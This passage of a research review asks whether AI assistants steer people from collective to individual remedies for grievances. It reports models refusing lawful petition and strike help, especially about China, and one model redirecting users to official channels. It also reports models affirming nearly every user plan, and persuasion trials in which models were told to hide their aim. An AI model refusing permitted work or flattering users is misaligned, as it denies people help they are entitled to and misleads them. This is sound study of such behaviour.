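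The last row of the table matters most for complaints that people have not yet named. A worker who asks how to live on less money has already framed the problem as her budget. If the assistant accepts that framing, it gives her a budget and doesn't ask why she has less money. People challenged the premise of a question in 40 per cent of cases and the models in 10 per cent. But a challenge need not point to a public cause, since a stranger on Reddit may just tell her to stop spending. And accepting the premise helps organizers when the question is already about organizing, such as how to word a petition.

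Flattery may also protect people from blaming themselves. In a separate test, the models received 2,000 posts from people who had asked Reddit whether they were in the wrong and had been told that they were. On average, the models sided with the writer in 42 per cent of cases. This is bad advice for someone who has mistreated a friend, but it could help a worker who wonders whether she is being unreasonable about the breaks, because, as Felstiner and his colleagues argued, people who blame themselves are less likely to complain. Together, the two tests suggest that an assistant would more often individualize the remedy than the cause, telling her that her anger is justified and then suggesting a walk.

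### How models explain success and failure

Psychologists divide explanations of success and failure into internal ones, such as effort and ability, and external ones, such as luck and the difficulty of the task. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, tested which kind language models favor. They wrote short accounts of people succeeding or failing at school, at work, in sport and in seven other areas of life. Each came with four possible explanations, one for each of the causes just named. The researchers then recorded the probability that a model gave to each explanation and calculated

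*d* = (effort + ability) − (difficulty + luck).

If a model gives effort a probability of 0.5, ability 0.1, difficulty 0.25 and luck 0.15, then *d* is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, a mild lean towards internal causes.

Raj and her colleagues mainly tested whether the explanations changed with a person's gender, race, religion or nationality, and found that they did. The models also differed in which causes they favored overall. Aya-Expanse-8B, the smallest of the three main models, tended to attribute both successes and failures to difficulty and luck. The larger Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B favored effort and gave the least weight to difficulty, although Qwen also often attributed failures to luck. If that pattern extended to today's much larger assistants, they might be quicker to suggest that a struggling person should try harder. But three models from three developers are thin evidence for a trend with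 size, even though the researchers also compared three sizes of Llama.

All three models also shifted towards internal explanations when a prompt described two people failing at the same task rather than one. This is surprising because a second failure is some evidence that the task is hard, just as ten similar marriages persuaded Hanisch's group that the cause lay outside each marriage. If assistants treated grievances the way these models treated failures, a worker who mentioned that her colleague was short of money too could get a more personal explanation than one who mentioned only herself.

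Multiple-choice questions are weak evidence for that conclusion. The prompts gave a name, a background and an outcome, with almost nothing about the circumstances. None of the four explanations was a decision by an employer or a government, so the models could not have picked one. An external explanation such as bad luck would not necessarily help a worker to complain either, because nobody is responsible for luck. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that free-form answers might differ. The warehouse worker who mentions management's notice has also supplied the cause herself, much as Iyengar's viewers already knew that the economy caused unemployment.

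### Social problems and political attitudes

In UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, Hamish van der Ven of the University of British Columbia describes an early audit in which he and his students asked four chatbots about the causes and consequences of nine environmental challenges, and the solutions to them. They published the results in December 2024. The chatbots avoided radical solutions, such as giving up on endless economic growth, and mostly proposed gradual ones, such as wider use of sustainable technology and more public education. They also blamed governments much more often than businesses or financial organizations.

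Van der Ven sees this as a bias that protects powerful companies. It is less clearly a bias towards individual responsibility. Blaming a government means blaming an institution that people can petition or vote out, and subsidizing clean technology is a public policy, even if a cautious one. Public education fits the individual frame better, because it tries to change what people do without changing the rules. The audit is also old. According to The University Network's *Study Uncovers Biases in AI Chatbots’ Environmental Discussions*, the chatbots included GPT-4 and Claude 2, both released in 2023.

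More recent work has found that models give fairly progressive answers, at least about the environment. Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, gave 31 models the questions from a long-running German survey of environmental attitudes, which scores people's feelings and beliefs about the environment separately, from 0 to 10. Nineteen models scored above the average German on both, and four scored below on both. The researchers found no consistent difference by model size or country of origin. They also cite several earlier studies in which models gave left-leaning answers on politics more generally, though they did not test this themselves.

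Even if assistants lean left, this survey doesn't show that they favor unions and tenants' groups, because a person can score well by favoring either individual or collective remedies. Agreeing that "each and every one of us is responsible" for the environment raises the score, and so does anger at Germany for missing its climate targets. The models' answers on policy were also moderate. Most answered that emitting a ton of carbon dioxide should cost between 50 and 200 euros, whereas Germany's environment agency estimates the damage at 300. The researchers warn against reading much into the prices, because models handle large numbers poorly. Still, a model can express more concern than the public and also recommend gradual solutions, as van der Ven's chatbots did.

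An opinion in a survey also differs from advice in a conversation. A model could choose "agree" for a survey statement that employers have too much power and still answer a message about tiredness with tips on sleep.

The models' attitudes also changed with what users said about themselves. Kunkel and colleagues added a sentence in which the user claimed to be, for example, a CFO or an environmental campaigner, and measured how far the scores for feelings and beliefs moved. The average shift was 0.74 points for GPT-5.2, 1.63 for Grok 4.1 and 1.93 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A worker who says she is a shop steward may therefore get different advice from one who says she has never been in a union.

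This complicates the idea that an assistant acts like a single adviser who leans the same way with everyone. If replies follow what people already think, forty workers with different opinions would get somewhat different answers, and more of the errors would cancel out. Timid and bold workers would each hear advice that matched their temperament, which would preserve the spread of thresholds that Granovetter found important. But if all forty write only that they are tired and short of money, the replies will still lean the same way.

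### Requests for help with organizing

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested what happens when a user has already decided to act with others. They wrote 216 political requests in the voice of an ordinary citizen. Half asked for help organizing a lawful, peaceful action, such as a petition, boycott or strike. The other half asked for help with research or writing that the person would do alone. Some requests supported a government policy and others opposed it. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place, which differed only in the place names and the government.

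The researchers sent the prompts in English to ten models. A reply counted as a refusal only if it gave none of the help requested, so a hedged or partial answer counted as help.

| Models | Refused, about China | Refused, about a foreign democracy | Refused, about a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| – Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | – |
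| – DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | – |
| – Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | – |
| – Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | – |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

"Foreign" here means outside China, so the middle column includes requests about Chicago, Seattle and other American cities. The American models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They refused none of the 288 requests about democracies, so they gave at least some help with every strike, boycott and sit-in in those countries. The two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

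Requests to organize met more refusals than requests to write something alone.

| Models | Organizing with others | Acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Four American models | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Four Chinese models | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Two small open-weight models | 48.6% | 5.6% |

Nearly all the American models' refusals concerned organizing in China. Judging from the percentages, these models refused about 45 per cent of such requests. Even when the request supported the government, the Chinese models refused to help with organizing 53.7 per cent of the time and with writing 23.6 per cent of the time. Requests to organize book drives and blood donations were refused far less often than political ones, so organizing itself was not the main trigger.

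Kimi gave the clearest example in these audits of an assistant steering someone from collective action to an individual route. It produced a practical plan for organizing a petition in a Canadian city, but when asked to help with the same petition in Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user towards official channels. When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, the Chinese models refused outright less often, but 23 per cent of their answers were qualified or evasive, compared with 2 per cent in English.

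The strikes in the test covered only three of the eighteen topics: a minimum wage, a pension reform and new rules for unions. All were political strikes, aimed at a government rather than an employer. A joint letter about breaks is much milder, so a worker in a democracy who asks an American assistant to help write one will almost certainly get help. That supports the optimists' claim that assistants make organizing easier for people who have already thought of it. But Liu and colleagues did not test whether a model would suggest a joint letter to someone who had only asked what to do about her pay, and a model that helps with every strike people request might still never suggest collective action itself.

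### Why assistants answer this way

The comforting, cautious style is fairly new. *TuringAdvice* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) asked people to compare models' advice with the top Reddit answer to the same problem. GPT-3, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT, gave advice at least as helpful as the human answer in 4 per cent of cases, and the best model did so in 14 per cent. GPT-3 also often produced hateful language. Its developers had trained it only to continue text, so imitating what people write online does not automatically make a model warm and cautious. But GPT-3 was far less capable than current models, and nobody measured how much of its advice was about coping.

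One example in the same paper shows that good human advice can also be individual. A high-school student who had suffered a panic attack during a dissection faced another dissection, and her teacher had refused to give her a different assignment. The human adviser suggested emailing a counselor or someone else above the teacher. That was probably the right advice, but other distressed students would still have to make their own complaints.

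Training data are one possible cause of the current style. Models are trained on many kinds of writing, including much of the therapeutic language that Rose and Illouz described, and an average of all that advice would be milder than the verdicts of one blunt forum. To test whether models could produce the blunter style, van Nuenen told them to answer 500 posts as a commenter on that forum would. The gap between models and people shrank by 48 per cent for hedging and 38 per cent for recommendations to leave, so the models had learned something of the style but did not use it by default. But the gap in permission to act grew by 77 per cent, so the imitation was uneven. The test doesn't rule out averaging, because a model whose default is an average would also change when told whom to imitate.

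Another possible cause is preference training, in which developers collect judgments about which of two replies is better, then train the model to produce more of the preferred kind. Cheng and her colleagues looked at 1,404 personal questions in three public collections of such judgments. The preferred replies contained more comfort and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to offer only coping advice or to accept the question's premise. On this evidence, preference training is a plausible explanation for the tone of the advice but a weak one for its content. It might still contribute to the content when both replies offer only coping advice, because the person choosing between them cannot reward anything else. Companies' own data may also differ from the public collections.

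Companies may also want to avoid liability. If an assistant tells someone to confront her employer and she loses her job, the assistant's maker may face a lawsuit or bad publicity. Advice to rest and reflect carries less of that risk. Van Nuenen considers corporate caution, and the safety training that implements it, a likely reason for the style he found. But his study compares finished models that differ in data, design and training, so it can't separate the effects of each. None of the audits compared a company's models before and after a change in its legal risk.

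The refusals in China are the closest thing to a test of legal pressure. Chinese rules in force since 2023 require AI services to restrict content that threatens state power or social stability. Chinese models were far more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about another country, as one would expect if companies were worried about breaking the law. But Liu and her colleagues say their design can't show that the law caused the refusals, and the American models had a weaker version of the same pattern. Pressure to block political organizing also wouldn't explain why a model answers a question about rent with advice on boundaries.

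Some of the caution may need no special explanation. A careful person might also hesitate to tell a stranger to leave her marriage after reading a post that gives only her side, with no way to check what she left out. There is less reason to hesitate over the warehouse worker's breaks, because the worker can paste management's notice into the conversation, and its first line shows that it is addressed to all staff.

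## Trials of how conversations with AI change what people do

Audits examine only the model's reply. To learn what people do next, researchers run trials that randomly assign some people to discuss a problem with a model, and others to discuss something unrelated or talk to nobody. The results depend heavily on the model's instructions. In some trials the model gave advice on request, roughly as an assistant would in ordinary use, while in others it was instructed to get people to sign, give or help. The warehouse worker will normally get advice, so the advice trials are the better guide to her case, although the persuasion trials have more often recorded real actions.

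### How often people follow advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people, broadly representative of the British public, for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a ninth discussed hobbies. The researchers varied the model's instructions across the eight groups, for example by telling it to be specific or by giving it details about the person. A filter replaced any reply that looked harmful. The replies were therefore close, but not identical, to the model's default ones.

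Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of those who had talked about hobbies. The share was lower for careers (65 per cent) than for health (73 per cent). It was lowest among people with the most serious problems, though 62 per cent of them still reported doing what the model suggested.

These rates are much higher than in the invented example, where two of ten workers acted on a more individual answer and the joint letter lost one signature. If six had acted on it, the letter would have lost three.

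However, people counted as having followed the advice even if they had already planned to do what the model suggested, such as updating a résumé. People may also have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers hoped they had. The 16-point gap is between people who got advice about problems and people who got advice about hobbies, so it doesn't show how many people did something they would not have done anyway. Nobody in the trial got advice from a human, and the researchers did not record whether the advice involved acting with other people.

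People were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which is encouraging for organizers. This is only a correlation, but if surprise does make people more willing to follow advice, a worker who had never thought of asking her colleagues about the breaks might be quite likely to do so if an assistant suggested it.

Immediately after the conversation, people in the advice groups had slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed hobbies, by 0.09 on a score that combined ten questionnaires. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared and well-being in both groups was roughly back to its starting level. So if ordinary advice weakens collective action, it probably doesn't do so by keeping people contented for weeks. However, the score did not measure anger at anyone in particular. Everyone in the trial had also talked to an AI, so the comparison could not detect a calming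 effect shared by all such conversations.

### Advice with money at stake

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) recorded a real decision instead of relying on what people said they had done. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, some participants discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest had no discussion. The researchers explained the decision to the model and instructed it to stay on the subject, but did not ask it to encourage giving.

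People who talked to the model donated £25.80 on average, those who talked to a person £28.30, and those who talked to nobody £30.40. None of the differences was statistically significant. But the experiment was fairly small, and the results are compatible with the model having changed donations by anything from a decrease of about £10 to an increase of about £1. The amount people had planned to give before the conversation explained roughly two-thirds of the variation in what they gave afterwards.

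This trial also helps with a weakness of the audits, which mostly compared models with blunt commenters on Reddit. Here the human advisers were ordinary participants who had almost the same instructions as the model. The model still affirmed the person's plan in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the human advisers. So the tendency to go along with the user is not just an effect of choosing Reddit as the comparison. (About a third of the people with a human adviser did not believe that the adviser was human, but the donation results were the same without them.)

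Maier and colleagues also asked the model directly what it would do with the money. It gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 tries. When it advised people and named an amount, the amount averaged £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. A model's opinion, measured on its own, can therefore be a poor guide to the advice it gives in conversation. This is a reason to be careful with surveys of models' attitudes, such as the one by Kunkel and colleagues. A model that strongly favors collective remedies in a questionnaire might still suggest a budget to a worker who seems to want one.

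### Personal advice and willingness to act collectively

*Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that comes closest to testing whether an AI adviser crowds out collective action. The participants were 1,201 Americans whom a short questionnaire had classed as "Alarmed" about climate change, the most worried of six categories.

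One group talked for about six minutes to a version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had set up as a climate adviser. It had information about how much different habits reduce emissions and about each person's circumstances, so that it would not, for example, recommend a heat pump to a tenant. A second group talked to plain GPT-4.1, a third searched the web without AI summaries, and a fourth did none of these. The researchers suggested questions about personal habits, such as how to cut one's own emissions most effectively.

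Everyone then rated how likely they were to take 14 personal actions, such as eating a vegetarian diet, and three collective ones: contacting elected officials, donating money and volunteering. They also rated their support for nine climate policies.

| Group | High-impact personal actions (1–5) | Collective actions (1–5) | Policy support (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI climate adviser | 3.56 | 4.06 | 85.8 |
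| Plain GPT-4.1 | 3.43 | 3.94 | 84.6 |
| Web search | 3.36 | 3.90 | 85.6 |
| No intervention | 3.40 | 4.04 | 85.3 |

The climate adviser raised people's intentions to take high-impact personal actions compared with a web search. The increase over no intervention narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons, and the adviser did not clearly outperform plain GPT-4.1. Willingness to act collectively was almost the same with the adviser (4.06) as with no intervention (4.04), and so was support for policies. The conversation about personal habits did not appear to reduce either.

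A null result like this limits how large the effect is likely to be, though it can't prove that there is none. Based on the averages and spreads that Remshard and colleagues report, the adviser's true effect on collective willingness probably lies between a fall of 0.14 standard deviations and a rise of 0.18. That would rule out a drop as large as the 0.30 that Hagmann and colleagues found in support for a carbon tax when they offered people a nudge, but not one as small as the 0.12 that Sparkman and colleagues found after people ticked off their energy-saving habits.

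The adviser also raised personal intentions only slightly, by about 0.18 standard deviations compared with no intervention. Even if crowding out were strong, so that collective willingness fell by half as much as personal intentions rose, the drop would have been only 0.09 standard deviations, too small for a trial of this size to detect reliably.

High starting scores are another difficulty. Participants already averaged about 4 out of 5, so the trial could easily have missed a mobilizing effect, though scores had plenty of room to fall. The greater problem is that people this worried about the climate may be the least likely to feel that they have done enough. Crowding out might be stronger among people who care only moderately, and the trial excluded them.

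Two of the questions that everyone answered beforehand may also have hidden an effect. One asked people to describe what they already did about climate change, much like the checklist that lowered support for a carbon tax in Werfel's study in Japan. If answering it had the same effect here, it would have lowered scores in all four groups, including the one with no intervention, so comparing the groups would not reveal it. The other question asked whether the fossil fuel industry stresses individual action to shift blame from itself. People who had just considered this might have been less likely to treat a vegetarian diet as a substitute for regulation.

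The researchers measured intentions right after the conversation, before anyone had changed a habit. People might feel they have done their share after a year of eating less meat and cycling to work, but not after only promising to do so. The three collective actions were also ones a person can take alone and safely, without persuading a colleague or risking a job.

Plain GPT-4.1 comes closest to a default reply, since its only added instructions were about format. People in that group were less willing to act collectively than those who had no intervention, by 0.10 points. Remshard and colleagues did not test that difference, and it is small enough to be due to chance. Web searchers scored lower still, at 3.90. If reading about personal habits does make people a little less willing to act collectively, the trial provides no evidence that an assistant has a larger effect than the search engine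 many of them would otherwise have used.

### Who hears about the next problem

A conversation with an AI assistant might change whom a person turns to next time, even if it doesn't change their views. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall an important emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or another person. In two experiments, they then assigned partners at random, so many people did not get the one they had chosen. People who talked to the AI became more willing to choose an AI in the future, including those who had wanted a human.

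Shi and colleagues worked with OpenAI on a study in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. When the conversations turned personal, people's preferences for discussing personal issues shifted from humans towards AI.

This could matter more for the forty workers than the content of any single reply. If each also takes the next problem to an assistant, fewer of them will find out that they share it. But the study measured preferences, and a person who prefers to discuss a breakup with ChatGPT may still complain to coworkers about management. Also, the human partners in the two experiments were strangers online, so the results don't show that an assistant displaces a friend or colleague.

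### Persuading people to sign and give

When researchers tell a model to get people to act, it often succeeds. For *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two trials with 14,779 adults in the UK. Leading models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty, electoral reform and the ban on work for people seeking asylum. The researchers told the models to hide this aim. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate page, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the campaign.

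The conversations, which lasted about seven minutes, made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign the petition in the first trial and 19.7 points more likely in the second, compared with people who talked to a model about a neutral subject such as recycling. In the first trial, people also gave slightly more of their bonus pay, about 8 pence on average, to the organization behind the petition.

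In the earlier arithmetic, organizers made up their losses if one in ten people who asked got a mobilizing reply worth five percentage points. If such a reply were worth 12.8 points, one in 25 would be enough. But 12.8 points is a generous assumption, because signing an online petition takes a minute and carries little risk, whereas a worker who signs a letter to management reveals her name to the people who set her shifts. The petition in the trial also already existed, and the model spent the whole conversation promoting it.

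Both trials also compared changes in opinion with changes in action. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first trial, the correlation between the rise in support for a petition and the rise in signatures was 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies at changing opinions and the worst at producing signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points.

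The lack of a correlation is not conclusive. With only eight strategies, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance, and most of the strategies were about equally effective at producing signatures. Still, it weakens any argument that infers a change in behavior directly from a change in feelings or opinions, including the one behind the earlier estimate for chatbots that calm people down.

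Hackenburg and colleagues found a plausible reason for the mismatch when they grouped people by their prior views. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. The analysis was exploratory, but the result fits the common experience of agreeing with a cause for years without acting on it.

The forty workers probably resemble the people who already agreed, since few will need convincing that unpaid breaks are bad. Explaining at length why the cut is unfair might therefore achieve less than asking a worker which colleague she could talk to first, and when. An audit that counts how often models recognize an injustice would not distinguish between these two responses.

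### AI compared with professional fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by another team led by the same researcher, compared a model with professional fundraisers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Before deciding, some exchanged messages with one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had collected money for the charity for seven years. Others talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve. Participants did not learn whether they were talking to a canvasser or the model.

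Compared with people who had an unrelated conversation, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to the model gave 21.3 pence more. Part of the model's advantage may come from writing long messages almost instantly. In a separate experiment on political opinions, when the researchers slowed models down and shortened their messages to match champion debaters, the models' advantage disappeared.

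An assistant with the right instructions could therefore recruit capably for a union that can't afford many organizers, but it may not do better than a good shop steward. The canvassers were strangers to the people they wrote to, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI may have no such advantage over someone the listener knows and trusts. A steward can also promise to sign the letter herself, which may matter more than any argument to a worker who is waiting for others to go first.

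### How long the effects last

The same researchers went back to their participants in September 2026, in one of the longest follow-ups of persuasion by AI. In the experiments on political opinions, conversations with AI had moved people's views by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale. Five to ten months later, 1.9 points remained. Human persuaders had moved views by 7.3 points, and the 0.4 points that remained could have been chance. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers gave people a new £1 bonus and detected no remaining effect of the earlier conversation, whether with a canvasser or the model.

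How much this decay matters depends on the action. The warehouse will stop paying for breaks on Monday, and the workers could write and sign a letter within a few days, while most of a conversation's effect might remain. Their signatures would still stand if their enthusiasm later faded. A union drive that takes eight months would need to keep renewing people's interest through further conversations or, more usually, meetings and friendships.

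The effect of a discouraging reply may wear off in the same way, but it can still have a lasting effect on the group. A worker who received a budget and some advice about sleep could decide to sign the letter by the following month. But if the letter fell short of the ten signatures it needed without hers, the organizers may have given up by then.

### Appeals to a shared identity

The review by van Zomeren and colleagues suggested that an assistant might encourage a worker to act by treating her as one of forty workers. No trial has tested this idea with workers. The closest trial is about how White Americans see Latin American immigrants.

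Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, analyzed conversations between GPT-4o and 658 White Americans not of Latin American descent. In one group, the model argued that immigrants and people born in the country are all Americans. In others, it argued that immigrants are both American and Latin American, or that immigrants and people born in the country are separate groups. In a control group, it talked about technology. Participants then said how willing they were to help immigrants by giving money or goods, or by actions such as signing petitions. They could also sign up for emails from three organizations that help immigrants.

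Both of the inclusive arguments made people less likely to see immigrants as a separate group. Effects on helping were much weaker.

| Outcome | Shared American identity | Dual identity | Separate identities | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to give (1–7) | 3.25 | 3.20 | 3.00 | 3.07 |
| Willingness to act (1–7) | 3.85 | 3.54 | 3.51 | 3.45 |
| Email sign-ups (0–3) | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

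Willingness to act was 0.40 points higher in the group that heard about a shared American identity than in the control group, but the overall test across the four groups was not significant. The groups were also no longer fully comparable after the researchers excluded people who could not say afterwards what the chatbot had mainly talked about. Even after they loosened this check, about a third of the shared-identity group failed it, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Those who remained may have been more attentive or more sympathetic than those excluded.

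The trial suggests that it's easier to change how people sort others into groups than to get them to act on that change. But its participants were deciding whether to help other people, often with no benefit to themselves. The warehouse workers already share an employer, a canteen and a pay cut, so reminding one of them of the thirty-nine others wouldn't require her to adopt a new idea of who belongs, and she would gain if the group succeeded. Email sign-ups were also so rare in every trial group that only a large effect would have shown up clearly.

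### From instructions to default replies

These trials leave little doubt that a model can mobilize people when someone instructs it to. A union could set up an assistant to ask every worker whether her colleagues have the same problem, and an employer could set one up to send every complaint to the personnel department. Most people use assistants that have been given neither instruction. How the default replies of those assistants affect what people do is still an open question, which the persuasion trials can't answer.

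The best evidence on ordinary political conversation comes from *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), in which 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six leading models. Most discussed public policies, such as free college tuition for people who can't afford it and a payment of $1,000 a month to every adult. The researchers gave the models little instruction beyond acting as a discussion partner. About 44 per cent of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Average opinions also moved, but by less than in earlier research in which models were instructed to persuade. Models can therefore influence people's views without being instructed to, but the study did not measure whether anyone acted differently afterwards.

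Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the six models in how they changed people's views, which fits the concern that a dozen assistants may offer less variety than their number suggests. But they also found that people's opinions were slightly more spread out after the conversations than before, though the change was not clearly larger than in a control group that discussed travel. The researchers suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear.

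That explanation fits the lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues, in which the model affirmed nearly nine in ten plans. If assistants mostly encourage whatever the user already plans to do, their effect on the forty workers would depend on what each one types. An assistant would tell a worker who is thinking of asking for Saturday overtime that this is a sensible idea, and would say the same to one who wants to ask her colleagues about a letter. This might make bold workers a little bolder and cautious workers more settled in their caution, and in Granovetter's model such a wider spread can help an action get started. But a worker who has no plan, and writes only that she is tired and short of money, gives the assistant nothing to affirm. The audits suggest that she would often get comfort and advice about coping.

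Researchers also paid all the participants in these trials, typically about £12 an hour in the British ones, and often required them to stay for a set time or number of messages. This gave participants a reason to pay attention that ordinary users lack. In the experiments on political opinions, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Ordinary users can leave whenever they like, and would be especially likely to if the assistant kept bringing up a petition they hadn't asked about. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge in both of their papers that it would be hard to get so much attention outside a paid study. The gains in signatures and donations are therefore probably higher than a campaign could expect from the public.

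It is harder to tell whether trials of advice overstate or understate the effect on ordinary users. Ordinary users may skim, but they also choose when to ask and ask about their own problems, and many return daily to an assistant that stores earlier conversations. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, giving the model a few details about the person raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. An assistant with a year of details about a worker's rent, sleep and difficult supervisor has far more to draw on, but no trial has lasted long enough to measure the effect.

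## Experiments on opinions in AI-assisted writing

A worker who decides to act on a grievance usually has to write something to reach anyone in power, such as a letter to management, a petition, a public post or a comment on a proposed law. Many people now write with AI, either asking an assistant for a draft or accepting suggestions as they type. The model can then affect the grievance again, and the text goes to readers who may never have used an assistant.

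A writing tool could affect the forty workers' letters in three ways. It could change what a worker believes about the breaks, such as by suggesting arguments for the company's side. It could change what her letter says without changing her view, turning "give us back our pay" into "I would welcome a conversation". And it could make the forty letters alike, even if each is as strong as it would have been without the tool. Researchers have tested all three effects, though mostly with essays on public issues.

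### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

Much of the work on writing and belief builds on an experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For half of them, the researchers set the tool to suggest text arguing that social media is good, and for the other half, text arguing that it is bad.

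The tool changed the posts more than it changed the writers' opinions. It shifted the opinions expressed in the posts by about 0.5 standard deviations, although only 11.5 per cent of sentences came entirely from the model. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of people who had used the favorable tool said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. That is a shift of 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical tool shifted opinions by 0.19 in the other direction. Few people noticed the slant. Even when the tool contradicted their own view, only 30 per cent thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

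*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in schools. On a five-point scale, those who received suggestions in favor of tests ended up nearly half a point closer to that position than people who wrote alone. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing and shifted less, so new information doesn't fully explain the effect. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted no suggestions, but this is weaker evidence because people who refuse suggestions may already differ from others.

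In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions and, weeks later, had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who saw biased suggestions shifted their opinions in the direction of the bias, while the control group did not. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

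The researchers told some people about the bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards, but both groups' opinions shifted as much as those of people who were told nothing. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so the shifts may have faded later, as most of the effect of persuasive conversations with AI does.

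In all three experiments, the researchers deliberately made the model one-sided. The results therefore show what an employer could do if it controlled the suggestions in its staff's email, but not what ordinary tools do. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, when people argued firmly for the other side, the model began to continue their argument, so the researchers inserted a hidden reminder before the writer's latest sentence to maintain the bias. A tool without such instructions might help an angry worker write an angrier letter.

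The effect on action is probably small for any one person. Suppose a slanted tool weakened a worker's sense of injustice by 0.2 standard deviations, the same size as the opinion shift in the 2023 survey. In Van Zomeren's review, the correlation between injustice and behavior was 0.21. Even if that correlation were entirely causal, her participation would fall by about 0.04 standard deviations.

### Essays that take no side

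An AI tool can also change the opinion in a text without changing the writer's mind. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, however they liked. Twenty-eight of the 55 used it for less than 40 per cent of their text, including 12 who refused to let it write any. The other 27 were heavy users. Another model, GPT-4o, then judged whether each essay argued that money leads to happiness, argued that it doesn't, or stayed neutral.

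The share of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher among heavy users than among people without AI. This is a relative rise, so the gap in percentage points depends on the share among people without AI. If that share was 10 per cent, the share among heavy users would be 17 per cent, a gap of seven points. If it was 42 per cent, the share among heavy users would be 71 per cent, a gap of 29 points. With groups this small, a seven-point gap could easily be chance. The researchers found a statistically significant difference, and its size fits shares of roughly 42 and 71 per cent.

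Even a gap of 29 points amounts to only about eight essays among 27 heavy users. The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but people chose how much to use it. Those with no firm view about money and happiness may have been the most willing to let a model write for them, so some of their essays would have been neutral anyway. It is also natural to answer "up to a point" to a question about money and happiness, but not to one about unpaid breaks. GPT-4o judged the essays, so the result depends on how one model distinguishes a mild opinion from none.

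Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the results as people who had written alone. People may therefore be satisfied with a letter that understates their view, and not correct it.

Abdulhai and colleagues also tested whether people can avoid the problem by writing first and using AI only to edit. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each essay came with an expert's comments and the student's second draft. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to three models, then used a program to compare how much the students' and the models' revisions changed the meaning. The students made small changes that shifted the meaning in many directions. The models made larger changes and mostly shifted the essays in the same direction, even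 when told only to fix the grammar.

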